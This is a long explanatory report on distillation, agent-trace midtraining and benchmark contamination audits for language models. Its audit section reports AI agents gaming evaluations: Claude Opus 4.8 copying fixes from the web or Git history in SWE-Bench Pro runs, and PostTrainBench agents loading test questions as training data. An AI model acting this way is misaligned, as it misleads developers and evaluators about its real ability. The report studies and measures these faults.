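| LongCodeBench, 64,000 tokens | 27.4 | 31.1 | 30.3 |
| APTBench (single steps of agent work) | 29.0 | 30.1 | 29.7 |
| GSM-8k (school mathematics) | 61.9 | 61.9 | 61.0 |

Models trained on traces scored slightly higher on most of the coding tests, although the largest difference on HumanEval was only four problems out of 164. The comparison put traces at a disadvantage because they are longer. A repository averages about 4,900 tokens as raw code and 12,100 as a refined trace. By these averages, the model with raw code was trained on each repository about 1.6 times, while the model with refined traces was trained on only two thirds of them, once each. But the traces contain the original code, so they use web text more efficiently, and developers would still need the repositories.

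Su, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Agents via Continual Pre-training*, applied a similar idea to search, using about 300 billion tokens to train Alibaba's AgentFounder. They combined facts from web pages, old search results and discarded traces into questions that are hard to look up. One question describes an air show indirectly and asks which buyer placed as many firm orders as options. A model then wrote an analysis and the first tool call, which the team didn't run, to avoid search fees. Because the team knew which facts went into the question, another model could judge whether the planned search would probably find them. For longer examples, the team added alternative choices at each step of existing traces.

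After this training and SFT, AgentFounder scored 39.9 on BrowseComp, compared with 30.0 for DeepSeek-V3.1 and 51.5 for OpenAI's Deep Research. These systems differ in too many ways for the comparison to show what the early traces contributed. AgentFounder does show that the approach can be used outside programming, and that a developer can make hundreds of billions of tokens of agent-like data without running tools, as long as it has web pages to start from.

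The developer of *IQuest-Q1* took the more expensive route of running an agent on each of its more than one million tasks to get midtraining data. Its account of midtraining doesn't include a version without the traces. The developer tracks progress partly by how well the model predicts unseen successful agent runs. Singhal and colleagues found that similar measures improved with midtraining but did not reliably predict scores after SFT.

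### The same tokens spent elsewhere

NVIDIA's comparisons don't establish whether traces should be used in midtraining rather than in another stage, because none of them used the same tokens for longer SFT or pretraining. NVIDIA kept SFT short partly because a very long SFT stage can reduce how much a model later gains from RL. Its own RL test lasted only 20 steps, during which the midtrained model kept its lead of about two points.

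Peng and colleagues turned traces into exercises, such as finding a passage in a long run or working out what a file contained after several edits, and tested them in both midtraining and SFT. Midtraining on the exercises did slightly better than midtraining on the raw traces. When they skipped midtraining and mixed the exercises into SFT, without increasing the total amount of SFT, the score on SWE-bench Pro rose from 24.2 to 31.1. Using the exercises in midtraining raised it to 36.4, so SFT alone achieved more than half of the gain. The rest may not be due to the exercises, because midtraining also included 30 billion tokens of general text, and they did not test midtraining on that text alone.

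Nearly all of these results come from single training runs on Nemotron or Qwen models, tested mainly on bug repair. Midtraining on agent traces may also weaken abilities outside agent work. After 100 billion tokens of midtraining at the learning rate NVIDIA chose for Lightning, the model's score on a set of mathematics problems fell from 79.7 to 61.7, even though a fifth of the mixture was replayed pretraining data. A learning rate one fifth as high kept the score at 78.8 but gave smaller gains on agent tasks in early runs. NVIDIA used the lower rate for Super, whose general abilities changed little over 65 billion tokens. Meta used a larger share of replayed pretraining data, 30% of its midtraining mixture, which *CWM* describes as essential for maintaining performance on standard tests.

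## Experiments on who the teacher is and whose traces the student learns from

In NVIDIA's midtraining experiments, the student imitated traces that other models had written. A developer can instead choose a different teacher, or have the student write the text and use the teacher only to score it. Either change can greatly affect what the student learns.

### Two ways to learn from a teacher

When a student imitates a teacher's text, training minimises

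imitation loss = −Σ log S(yₜ), where the teacher wrote y.

Here S(yₜ) is the student's probability for the token at position t. This is the usual SFT loss, and computing it requires only text from the teacher.

In on-policy distillation, the student writes y. The teacher then reads the same text and gives each token its own probability, T(yₜ). Training minimises the reverse KL divergence:

reverse KL = average of Σ (log S(yₜ) − log T(yₜ)), where the student wrote y.

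Reverse KL divergence measures how much more likely the student is than the teacher to write the student's text. It is zero when the two models give the same probabilities everywhere. It is called "reverse" because it averages over the student's text instead of the teacher's.

Suppose the agent in the invented March-report trace has found the faulty line and can either edit the file immediately or test it first. Each choice counts as one token, and a second token gives the file name. The student gives "edit" a probability of 0.6 and "test" 0.4, while the teacher gives them 0.1 and 0.9. Both models give the same probabilities for the file name.

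- If the student writes "edit report.py", the first token contributes log 0.6 − log 0.1 = 1.79 and the second contributes 0. Training makes "edit" less likely and leaves the file name alone.
- If it writes "test report.py", the first token contributes log 0.4 − log 0.9 = −0.81, and training makes "test" more likely.

The reverse KL divergence is the average over the student's choices, 0.6 × 1.79 + 0.4 × (−0.81) = 0.75.

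*On-Policy Distillation*, published by the American AI company Thinking Machines Lab in October 2025, gives a real example of the same pattern. A student model treated a question about ice cubes in a frying pan as pure arithmetic, without accounting for the ice melting. The teacher penalised the tokens that began the wrong line of reasoning, but not the wrong final answer, which followed predictably from that reasoning.

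Imitation gives a student little practice at recovering from its own mistakes. In the example, the teacher edits too early in 10% of its runs and the student in 60%, so the training text rarely covers a situation the student often gets into. Longer runs make this worse. If an agent has a 2% chance at each step of making a mistake that the teacher's traces never contain, it will make at least one such mistake in 38% of 24-step runs and 87% of 100-step runs. In on-policy distillation, the teacher also scores what the student does after such a mistake.

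On-policy distillation is limited too, because the teacher can only score steps that the student takes. If the student never tries a useful approach, training can't reinforce it. The developer also needs the teacher's probabilities for the student's text. *Confucius3-Math* (2025) notes that this normally requires the teacher's weights, and that using DeepSeek-R1 as the teacher would take at least one extra server to host it.

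### The cost compared with RL

Thinking Machines Lab trained Qwen3-8B-Base to imitate another model's answers to 400,000 prompts, which brought it to 60% on AIME 2024, a set of 30 competition mathematics problems. About 150 steps of on-policy distillation then raised the score to 70%. The company estimates by extrapolation that reaching 70% through imitation alone would take about 2 million prompts and 9 to 30 times as much computation as the on-policy stage. The higher figure includes the computation the teacher would use to write the extra answers. The on-policy stage depended on the earlier imitation training, which by the company's figures took about seven times as much computation as the on-policy stage itself.

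Alibaba had reported a similar saving in the *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025). The company's small models first imitated the outputs of larger ones, then went through on-policy distillation with Qwen3-32B or Qwen3-235B as the teacher. Thinking Machines Lab reproduces Alibaba's comparison of on-policy distillation with RL.

| Training | AIME 2024 | GPQA-Diamond (science questions) | GPU hours |
|---|---|---|---|
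| Imitation only | 55.0 | 55.6 | Not reported |
| Imitation, then RL | 67.6 | 61.3 | 17,920 |
| Imitation, then on-policy distillation | 74.4 | 63.3 | 1,800 |

The 1,800 hours do not include training the teacher, which can take much more computation than the distillation itself. In another experiment, Thinking Machines Lab trained Qwen3-8B-Base with RL for 70 steps, then used the result as the teacher for a fresh copy of the same base model. The copy caught up with the teacher in fewer than 10 steps, using an estimated 50 to 100 times less computation. The company's interpretation is that RL uses most of its computation to search for a strategy, which distillation can then copy without repeating the search. On-policy distillation can therefore pass on what RL has found with little computation, but only after the RL search has been done.

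It also needs very few prompts. Thinking Machines Lab repeated the experiment with a single mathematics problem. The student wrote 5,120 attempts at it and roughly matched its teacher on AIME 2024. Nearly all of the training signal came from the teacher's scores, so counting prompts or documents would badly understate how much the student was taught.

### Merging specialists

Large developers mostly use on-policy distillation to combine specialist models, because RL in one field can weaken a model in another. *MOPD* (Ma, Wei and colleagues, 2026) compared ways to combine them. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen3-30B-A3B, then used RL to train separate specialists in mathematics, instruction following and software engineering. "Gap closed" is the share of the difference between the starting model and the specialists recovered by each method, averaged over the three fields.

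| Method | Gap closed | SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0% | 35.8 |
| Averaging the specialists' parameters | 33% | 39.6 |
| RL on one field after another | 78% | 47.8 |
| Imitating the specialists' runs | 82% | 45.8 |
| Adding up the specialists' parameter changes | 86% | 48.8 |
| RL on all fields together | 88% | 48.8 |
| On-policy distillation from the specialists | 94% | 50.4 |
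| The specialists themselves | 100% | 51.2 |

Imitation did worst on software engineering, where it closed only 65% of the gap. Runs are longest in that field, so this is what one would expect if the student's own mistakes are the problem. On-policy distillation matched the specialists in instruction following and software engineering after about 25,000 to 30,000 attempts per field, compared with 150,000 or more for joint RL. But training each specialist had already taken at least 150,000 attempts. The main advantage may be organisational, since separate teams can train specialists at the same time and restart one without disturbing the others.

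Xiaomi used the method for MiMo-V2-Flash. According to the *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report*, the merged model scored 73.4 on SWE-bench Verified, close to the specialist's 74.2, and slightly beat the specialists in mathematics. But it closed only 2.9 points of a 9.2-point gap on BrowseComp, a web-search test, and its creative writing score fell from 90.1 to 86.2.

*Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), from NVIDIA, has similarly uneven results after two rounds of merging more than ten specialists.

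| Test | Before merging | Specialist | After merging | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 44.5 | 50.0 | 54.0 | 173% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 65.8 | 72.5 | 71.7 | 88% |
| GDPval (office work) | 28.9 | 49.5 | 46.7 | 86% |
| BrowseComp | 31.0 | 51.0 | 44.4 | 67% |
| LiveCodeBench (programming contests) | 87.4 | 92.4 | 89.0 | 32% |
| Humanity's Last Exam (academic questions) | 25.6 | 32.1 | 26.7 | 17% |

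NVIDIA attributes the poor result on Humanity's Last Exam to the specialist's training, in which it imitated about 37 billion tokens of reasoning written by DeepSeek-V4 models. The student had never seen this reasoning and rarely wrote anything similar, so the specialist had few chances to reinforce such reasoning. Xiaomi's results fit this explanation. Its BrowseComp specialist was the only one Xiaomi compared that was trained by SFT instead of RL, and it passed on the smallest share of its advantage.

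A short stage of imitation can sometimes fix this. Before merging, NVIDIA gave the student light SFT on examples from the specialists' own training data. With this warm-up, merging raised GDPval to 46.7 and BrowseComp to 44.4, compared with 35.3 and 33.0 without it. On Humanity's Last Exam the warm-up added only 0.4 points, so a few examples apparently could not replace the specialist's much longer training.

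According to *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026), NVIDIA avoided some of the mismatch in its next large model, Super, by branching the specialists from the same RL checkpoint that later became the student. In the second merging stage, it also replaced each specialist's probabilities with a mixture of 20% specialist and 80% frozen student. Even a token with zero probability under the specialist then keeps 80% of the frozen student's probability, which limits the penalty to about 0.22 (−log 0.8).

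Developers disagree about how much of the teacher's output to use. *DeepSeek-V4* compares the teacher's and student's probabilities for every possible token at each position, because scoring only the token the student wrote gives noisy estimates and can make training unstable. *Motif 3*, which merges seven specialists, uses only the written token. NVIDIA found in preliminary tests that matching more of the distribution gave worse results on some agent tasks, and Ma and colleagues found that using the teacher's 64 most likely tokens gave slightly worse results. The fuller comparison may work better in DeepSeek's setup, but DeepSeek reports no scores for using only the written token.

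### A model as its own teacher

Thinking Machines Lab also tested whether an earlier version of a model can restore skills that later training damaged. It trained Qwen3-8B on internal company documents mixed with ordinary chat data, then used the original Qwen3-8B as the teacher for on-policy distillation on chat prompts.

| Model | Questions about the documents | Following instructions |
|---|---|---|
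| Original Qwen3-8B | 18% | 85% |
| Trained on documents only | 43% | 45% |
| Trained on 70% documents, 30% chat | 36% | 79% |
| The same mixture, then distillation | 41% | 83% |

The original model contained little information about the documents, so distilling from it could hardly have taught the student their contents. The student learned those facts from text that people at the company had written, and distillation restored its behaviour, so neither kind of data could have replaced the other.

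*Distillation in 2026 (so far)* describes two uses of this idea in products. Zhipu ends the training of *GLM-5* with distillation from earlier checkpoints, to recover abilities that declined during successive stages of RL. Cursor's Composer 2.5 uses the current model as the teacher but adds a hint about the desired behaviour to its prompt. The student is the same model without the hint, and it learns to behave as if it had read the hint. The hint is the only new information, so its quality matters greatly. The blog post *SFT, RL, and On-Policy Distillation Through a Distributional Lens* warns that a model teaching itself in this way may penalise some tokens heavily just because of their style.

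### Whether the strongest model is the best teacher

A stronger teacher can make a student worse. Ma and colleagues replaced their teacher, a mathematics specialist, with Qwen3-235B-A22B, which is much larger and better at mathematics. The student's score on AIME 2026 fell from 54.5 before distillation to 51.6, whereas the specialist had raised it to 65.3. When they used the large model's 64 most likely tokens at each position, training collapsed and the score fell below 1. At the start of training, the reverse KL divergence per token was about 0.19 with the large teacher and 0.04 with the specialist, so the large model assigned low probability to much of the student's writing.

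Alibaba had used the same 235-billion-parameter model successfully as a teacher. But Alibaba's students had first imitated the larger models' outputs, so they probably wrote more like those models when on-policy distillation began. The warm-up in *Nemotron 3 Ultra* also supports this explanation. Even among related models, the larger teacher isn't always better. Thinking Machines Lab chose Qwen3-8B over Qwen3-32B to teach Qwen3-8B-Base because it worked slightly better.

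*Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* proposes two conditions for on-policy distillation to succeed. The teacher and student should reason in compatible ways, and the teacher must have abilities that the student's training has not already covered. A teacher that scores higher than the student isn't guaranteed to meet either condition.

The same pattern appears in other kinds of distillation. Weak students can struggle to learn from very long reasoning traces, and *Supervised Fine-Tuning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026) reviews studies in which shorter traces or smaller teachers helped them more. *Strong Teacher Not Needed?* (2026) reports that distillation during pretraining improved students even when the teacher was weaker than the student. With 300 billion training tokens, a 3.8-billion-parameter teacher gave better results than an 8-billion-parameter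 one, although that test used only one setting for the teacher's weight in training.

Students can also outperform their teachers. Logeswaran and colleagues' 24-billion-parameter web agent beat the 405-billion-parameter Llama model that had written traces for it. The agent learned only from segments that two judge models had approved, so the work it imitated was better than the teacher's usual output. *Eliciting Weak-to-Strong Generalization with On-Policy Reverse Distillation* (2026) reports a similar result on a set of logic puzzles, where a 0.6-billion-parameter student outperformed an 8-billion-parameter teacher. On the same puzzles, ordinary on-policy distillation collapsed midway through training and never matched the teacher.

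### Whether imitation transfers ability or style

An early worry about distillation was that students learn to sound like their teachers without becoming as capable. Thinking Machines Lab, citing *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (Gudibande et al., 2023), notes that a student can copy a teacher's style and confidence without necessarily matching its factual accuracy.

Newer results show that imitation can transfer much more than style, at least for mathematics and programming. Two older Qwen models, with 7 and 14 billion parameters, scored 55.5% and 69.7% on AIME 2024 after imitating 800,000 examples from DeepSeek-R1. AIME answers are whole numbers, so a model can't raise its score by sounding confident. On SWE-bench Verified, where a patch must pass tests to count, imitating a specialist's runs raised the score in Ma and colleagues' experiment by 10 points.

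These results don't refute the 2023 warning, which concerned facts. A long worked solution shows the student a procedure it can reuse on other problems, while an answer to a factual question mostly teaches that one fact. Filling the gaps in a student's knowledge would take an enormous number of such answers.

### How SFT affects later RL

A model that has imitated its teacher well isn't always the best starting point for RL. Kang, Kuchnik and colleagues (*Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training*, 2025) trained hundreds of models with up to 12 billion parameters and tested them on seven sets of mathematics problems. For Llama 3 8B, scores after SFT explained only 43% of the variation in scores after RL. Repeating the SFT examples more times raised Qwen3's score before RL well above the base model's but lowered its final score. Training on only the shortest examples also improved scores quickly during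 SFT but led to worse results after RL.

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested a more extreme case in *When RL Fails after SFT*. They gave a 4-billion-parameter model either 2 or 32 passes over the same mathematics examples, then applied the same RL in both cases.

| SFT | Average before RL | Average after RL | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 passes | 9.1 | 17.0 | 7.9 |
| 32 passes | 10.0 | 14.9 | 4.9 |
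| 32 passes, then partly reset | 5.4 | 17.5 | 12.1 |

After 32 passes, the model put nearly all of its probability on a single next token. RL learns by comparing different attempts, and this model produced few that differed. The team partly reversed the problem by averaging the model's parameters with those of the base model and resetting a small number of neurons. The resulting model had the worst score before RL but the best score after it.

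Results for agents were less clear. On a customer-service test after RL, Qwen3-8B scored 70.3 on retail tasks with the longer SFT and 78.3 with moderate SFT. On airline tasks, the version with longer SFT did better, scoring 19.9 versus 16.1.

The harm in these experiments came mainly from repeating examples or choosing easy ones. When Kang and colleagues gave Mistral NeMo 12B more distinct examples, its scores rose both before and after RL. A developer with many varied traces therefore has less reason to worry than one that reuses a small set. Kang and colleagues suggest predicting the result of RL from the model's loss on unseen examples and from pass@k with a large k.

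### Learning to reason without example traces

If RL produces most of a student's improvement, traces may matter mainly because they give RL a starting point. Some people who train models make this argument about Chinese developers that learn from American models. They think another model's traces help a student get its first successes, and RL on the student's own attempts then produces the large gains. A developer without such traces could sample many answers from its own model, use the correct ones for SFT and repeat, but this would take more computation. It would be harder to build varied tasks and verifiers that the model can't cheat.

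The best evidence for this view is DeepSeek-R1-Zero, introduced in January 2025. DeepSeek trained it by RL directly from a pretrained base model, without SFT on example traces, and it learned to work through problems in long chains of reasoning. The process was less efficient than starting from examples, and the model sometimes mixed languages in its answers. R1-Zero shows that a developer can do without reasoning traces in post-training, but not without web text, because RL could only reinforce correct attempts the base model could already make.

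A similar experiment would be harder to interpret today because the public web now contains reasoning traces from many models. A new base model may have learned from them during pretraining even if its developer never deliberately included any.

NVIDIA's results support the argument for some tasks but not others. In *Nemotron 3 Ultra*, RL after SFT raised the score on a telecom customer-service test from 55.7 to 82.7 and the BrowseComp score from 14.3 to 31.0. On GDPval, which tests office work, RL raised the score by only 5.7 points, to 28.9. Merging then added 17.8 points, but would have added only 6.4 without the warm-up on traces from a stronger model. Office work has no equivalent of a test suite, which may be why examples of how to do it gave the model more than a starting point.

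Small models are another exception. Alibaba's 8-billion-parameter model did better when it learned from a larger teacher's scores than when it was trained with RL, and learning from the scores took a tenth of the GPU hours. However, RL may well have produced the ability that the small model copied from the teacher.

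## Audits of leaked tests, faulty tasks and machine-written labels

Much of the evidence on agent traces consists of scores on SWE-bench Verified and similar benchmarks. A score can rise because the model got better at repairing software or because it had already seen the answers, and it can stay low because the tests reject correct repairs. In preference data, a label recorded as a person's judgement may have come from a chatbot. Several teams have inspected benchmarks, agent runs and training sets to see how common these faults are.

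### How solutions get into agent traces

A benchmark task based on a repaired bug has a public solution. The repair stays on GitHub and in every later release of the program, so it may be in a model's pretraining data. An agent can also look it up while working on the task, which *Success Is Not Self-Explanatory* (2026) calls "search-time contamination".

Git, the system most programmers use to track changes, stores every saved version of a project. Benchmark builders sometimes copy a whole repository and switch it back to the version before the bug was fixed. Unless they also remove the later changes from the history, an agent can find the fix in the container with one search. Poolside's *Through the looking glass of benchmark hacking* reports this fault in Multi-SWE-bench and in the code that builds SWE-PolyBench's containers. SWE-bench Multilingual had a milder version, in which labels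 for later releases could still lead an agent to the solution.

*Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains* (Jain) describes Cursor's audit of 731 runs of Claude Opus 4.8 on SWE-Bench Pro. An auditing agent read each run without knowing whether it had passed. It judged that Opus had found the fix on the web in 57% of runs and in Git history in 9%. Among successful runs, 63% had retrieved the fix. When Cursor removed the Git history and blocked most internet access, Opus 4.8's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%. Cursor's own model, Composer 2.5, fell from 74.7% to 54.0%, while the older Opus 4.6 lost less than a point.

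If 63% of successes involved a lookup, those successes made up about 55 points of Opus's score. Blocking lookups lowered the score by only 14 points, so Opus could apparently have solved about three quarters of those tasks without them.

A copied repair passes the tests, so a developer who trains on every successful run will also train on copied ones. The student model may then learn the benchmark's answers, or just a habit of looking answers up. *Feyospace-v1* (2026) describes using an AI judge to check raw tool calls and responses for leaked repairs before fine-tuning. Singhal and colleagues also filter for leaks, but they dropped at most 16 of the 8,935 runs removed from an early snapshot for copying a solution, since the other 8,919 were unfinished or stuck in loops. Either these agents had little access to solutions or the filters missed many copies, and checking a sample by hand would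 help settle which.

Agents that prepare training data can also introduce leaks. *PostTrainBench* (2026) tested how well agents could improve language models through post-training. Some agents loaded the benchmark's test questions directly as training data. Others used public datasets that already contained benchmark material, a leak that is harder to detect.

### Removing test questions by matching words

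Developers usually look for leaked test questions by searching the training data for word sequences, called n-grams, that also appear in the questions. *Rufus-Air* (2026) describes a typical check on 9.01 million fine-tuning examples. The team took about 20 evenly spaced eight-word phrases from each test question and removed any training example that contained at least half of them. This and the team's other checks removed 4,187 examples, or about 0.05%.

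A paraphrase can escape such a check. *Rethinking Benchmark and Contamination for Language Models with Rephrased Samples* (Yang, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) gives an example from GSM-8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The original begins "Janet's ducks lay 16 eggs per day", and the paraphrase begins "Janet's ducks produce 16 eggs each day". In both, Janet eats three eggs, bakes with four and sells the rest for $2 each, so the answer is $18.

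The original has 52 words, which form 43 overlapping ten-word sequences. An exact copy would match all 43, but the paraphrase matches none because the two versions share at most four words in a row, such as "muffins for her friends". An eight-word check would also miss the paraphrase.

Yang and colleagues trained Llama 2 13B on paraphrases of the GSM-8K test questions, and its score rose from 28.7% to 95.3%. This is an extreme case, because they paraphrased the test set deliberately. But they also found that CodeAlpaca, a training set written by GPT-3.5, contained paraphrases of 12.8% of the problems in HumanEval, a programming test. A teacher model can therefore put test questions into a student's training data without anyone copying them.

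Word matching also flags questions that weren't leaked. *SRPO* (2026) reports three matches between a reasoning dataset and the 500 problems of MATH-500, all of them stock phrases such as "find the value of x such that". *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), OpenAI's paper on GPT-3, reports that its overlap check flagged more than half the questions in a quarter of its benchmarks. Removing the flagged questions usually changed the scores very little, so either the check flagged too many questions or the leaks didn't help the model answer them.

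In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) searched all of Olmo 3's post-training data and a 1% sample of its pretraining data for "semantic duplicates", examples that teach a model how to solve a test question without sharing its wording. A program first found the texts closest in meaning to each question, and a language model then judged a selection of them. The team found at least one duplicate for every problem in MBPP, a set of short Python exercises, and for 76% of the programming-contest problems from CodeForces. They then tested how many of these duplicates the usual methods would remove.

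| Method | CodeForces | MBPP |
|---|---|---|
| 13-word sequences, as used for GPT-3 | 6.1% | 0.1% |
| 50-character strings, as used for GPT-4 | 6.5% | 0.3% |
| Olmo 3's own procedure | 5.8% | 0.1% |
| All tested methods together | 10.9% | 0.6% |

The 100% figure for MBPP partly reflects how simple its exercises are. One exercise is to write a function that flattens a nested list, and any large collection of code will contain such a function, so its presence is hardly a leak. Training on semantic duplicates of MBPP also raised the score on HumanEval from 55.3% to 67.0%, which suggests that the model learned something useful beyond MBPP.

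Other results look more like inflated scores. Spiesberger and colleagues fine-tuned three models on 10,000 examples, with and without rewritten versions of 125 puzzles from MuSR, a reasoning benchmark. When included, the rewritten puzzles made up 5% of the data. After ten passes through the data, the models trained on them scored 10 to 11 points higher on 125 other MuSR puzzles than the models trained without them. For Olmo 3, part of the gap arose because the model trained without the puzzles got worse during training. A developer whose synthetic tasks resemble a benchmark could see a similar gain even if the tasks passed every word-matching check.

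Exact copies of test questions also end up in training data. Spiesberger and colleagues found at least 49.5% of the test set of ZebraLogic, a logic benchmark, in Olmo 3's RL data. The Olmo team has since corrected this.

For software tasks, a developer can remove whole repositories instead of matching words. Singhal and colleagues removed SWE-bench repositories and copies of them from the repository data, and removed the repositories of several more benchmarks from the edit histories. This makes leaked repairs a less likely explanation for the gains from midtraining. The repairs may still have been in the base model's pretraining data, but all the versions they compared started from the same base model.

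### OpenAI's withdrawal of SWE-bench Verified

OpenAI built SWE-bench Verified in 2024 by having engineers review 1,699 existing tasks and keeping 500. It stopped reporting scores on the benchmark in February 2026 and gave its reasons in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026). The company had inspected 138 tasks that its model o3 did not solve consistently across 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and another team checked any fault they reported.

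They found serious faults in 59.4% of the 138 tasks, or 82 tasks:

- In 49 tasks, the tests required details of the solution that the description didn't mention. In one, the tests import a function called `get_annotation`, so a correct repair that uses any other name fails.
- In 26 tasks, the tests checked extra features. One task describes a single bug, but its tests come from a change that fixed three.
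- Seven tasks had other faults.

The 59.4% applies only to tasks that were difficult for o3. The 82 faulty tasks are 16.4% of the whole benchmark, although the other 362 tasks may contain more. Epoch AI has described the benchmark's error rate as relatively low, which fits 16% better than 59%. But even 16% is a serious problem when comparing the best models. The highest score at the time was 80.9%, which left about 95 tasks unsolved, and faulty tasks could account for most of them.

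Leaked answers are especially helpful on faulty tasks, because a model that has memorized the original fix can meet requirements missing from the task description. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one of them, the tests required an `edit_only` parameter that the description didn't mention, and the model's reasoning included the detail that this parameter had been added around version 4.1 of the software.

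OpenAI also had GPT-5 question three models about the tasks for up to 15 turns each. GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash each reproduced details of at least one original repair, in some cases word for word. GPT-5 could see the repairs and could have given hints, so a judge model checked the strongest examples for hints. OpenAI published examples but not how often each model reproduced a repair, so the effect of memorization on the models' scores is unknown.

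These faults make scores from different developers hard to compare. They matter less in experiments that train the same base model in two ways, because both versions are tested on the same faulty tasks and start with the same memorized material.

### SWE-Bench Pro and tasks written from scratch

OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement, then withdrew that advice in July 2026. By then, the best score on its 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. In OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automatic filter flagged 286 tasks for closer review. A review by AI agents, with a researcher making the final decision, judged 200 of them broken (27% of the benchmark), and a separate review by engineers judged 249 broken (34%). The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that the testing company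 Artificial Analysis had already dropped SWE-Bench Pro because some models copied solutions from project histories.

*SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) describes how Scale AI and Reflection AI repaired the benchmark, changing or removing 480 of its tasks (66%). The 66% isn't comparable with OpenAI's error rate, because 223 of those tasks had changes only to their grading files. The most common fault in the tasks themselves was testing for something the instructions didn't mention, which was the main problem in 141 tasks.

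One such task asked for a program that lists the applications on a Mac. When the program couldn't read an application's name, the hidden test required "Sample" for a file called Sample.app, but the instructions didn't mention dropping ".app". No model had solved the task until this rule was added to the instructions, after which all five systems tested solved it. To check repairs like this, a second engineer who hadn't seen the original solution had to pass the tests using only the new instructions.

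Claude Opus 5 solved 99.4% of the 642 remaining tasks with internet access blocked. Many earlier failures evidently came from faults in the tasks. But the repairs were public before these models were trained, and Dan and colleagues acknowledge that blocking the internet doesn't stop a model from remembering them.

Newly written tasks, such as those in DeepSWE, avoid this problem because they have no earlier repair for a model to remember or look up. Singhal and colleagues' midtraining raised the larger Nemotron model's score on DeepSWE by four points, and recalled repairs could not have caused that gain. It is therefore better evidence of ability than an equal gain on SWE-bench Verified, although the experiment didn't isolate the contribution of traces.

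Writing new tasks protects less against leaks once developers publish the tasks or agents' attempts at them, because these can end up in later training data. New tasks can also have bad tests, but developers can write the instructions and tests to match each other, whereas the tests in a pull request were written to check one particular change.

### Human labels written by models

People paid to supply human data can save time by using a chatbot. In 2023, Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West asked workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, to summarise medical abstracts. Using keystroke records and a text classifier, they estimated that 33% to 46% of the workers had used a language model. In a follow-up study, the estimated rate was about 30%. Asking workers not to use a language model and making it harder to use one, for instance by disabling copy and paste, cut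 that rate roughly in half.

Data companies now recruit more specialists, such as people with doctorates, but public evidence about machine-written work on their platforms is weak. Huxiu's *AI 数据公司凶猛* (2026), a Chinese article on the AI data industry, mentions reports that some suppliers have experts put their names to synthetic data. It gives no source or rate, so it shows that people in the industry suspect the practice but doesn't establish how common it is.

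According to Huxiu, suppliers review work before delivery, and some buyers train models with and without a batch of data to see whether it helps. Buyers have blacklisted suppliers whose data turned out to be very poor. Comparing models this way can identify data that doesn't help, but it would not catch machine-written answers that improve the model.

Preference labels are harder to check than written answers because a choice between A and B contains no wording for a classifier to examine. Checking whether labellers agree could even favour workers who cheat. In a study by Jin and colleagues, students agreed with language models more often than with each other, so a worker who secretly copied a model's choices would have looked more reliable than an honest one.

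Annotators can use language models legitimately. The most accurate annotators in the Skywork experiments used them openly to check facts and run code. Undisclosed use is a problem because a buyer may pay for new human judgement and instead receive labels distilled from a chatbot.

### AI judges that favour related students

An AI judge may prefer a model fine-tuned on the judge's own answers. Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Preference Leakage* with GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B. They had each model answer the same 30,000 prompts, then fine-tuned a separate copy of Mistral 7B on each set of answers. The three original models then compared these students' answers to two sets of chat questions. The researchers repeated the experiment with Qwen 2.5 14B as the student.

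For two judges i and j, let W(i, j) be the win rate that judge j gives to judge i's student, and let A(i) be the average of the win rates that the two judges give that student. The preference leakage score is

½ × [(W(i, i) − A(i)) / A(i) + (W(j, j) − A(j)) / A(j)].

The score is zero if both judges apply the same standard. If each judge gives its own student 62% of wins and the other judge's student 38%, the score is 24%, which is about the result for GPT-4o and Gemini with Mistral students. For GPT-4o and Llama, the score was close to zero with both student models, so the bias doesn't affect every pair of judges.

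It also depends on how closely the judge is related to the model that wrote the training answers. These are the average scores for Mistral students in the GPT and Gemini comparison.

| Relationship between writer and judge | Score |
|---|---|
| Same model | 23.6% |
| Writer fine-tuned on the judge's answers | 19.3% to 22.3% |
| Different models in the same series | 8.9% |
| Older series from the same family | 2.8% |

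Part of the effect comes from style. In a separate test, the score for GPT and Gemini fell from 17.5% to 9.0% when another model rewrote the answers to remove stylistic habits. The judges couldn't reliably recognise their own students' answers, but a small classifier was right 82% of the time about which of the three students had written an answer.

Training with DPO on the models' preferences between answers gave a score of 5.2%, compared with 23.6% for training to imitate their answers. A likely reason is that a label passes on much less of a model's style than a full answer does. The lower score suggests that the bias in Jin and colleagues' test, where GPT-4o scored models trained on GPT-4's labels, was probably modest.

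### Machine-written text on the web

Web text increasingly comes from language models too. In 2025, the marketing firm Graphite ran an AI-text detector on 65,000 English articles from Common Crawl and estimated that about half of recent ones were mainly machine-written. The search-software company Ahrefs examined 900,000 new pages from April 2025 and found some machine-written text in 74% of them, but only 2.5% appeared to be entirely machine-written. The estimates differ partly because they count different things, and both depend on detectors that make mistakes. Neither measures the share of machine-written text in training data, because developers filter out many of these pages.

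Daniotti and colleagues estimated that AI wrote about 30% of the Python functions that American programmers added to GitHub at the end of 2024. The share has probably risen since. Reasoning traces are harder to count, but people publish them in large collections. OpenThoughts-3, the dataset checked in *SRPO*, has about 1.2 million examples with reasoning written by an Alibaba model.

A developer can get the same model-written text from a website or directly from the model, so the line between web data and distillation depends partly on who prompted the model. Model-written text on the web also complicates experiments that compare web text with model-written data. To compare human writing with machine writing, researchers would need web text from before chatbots became common, or a reliable way to identify the machine-written part.

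### Private training data

Spiesberger and colleagues could search Olmo 3's training data only because the Allen Institute publishes it. Outsiders can check a closed model by trying to make it recite a test question, as OpenAI did, but this mainly finds text the model has memorised closely. A model trained on a paraphrase of the duck problem might solve it easily without being able to repeat the original wording.

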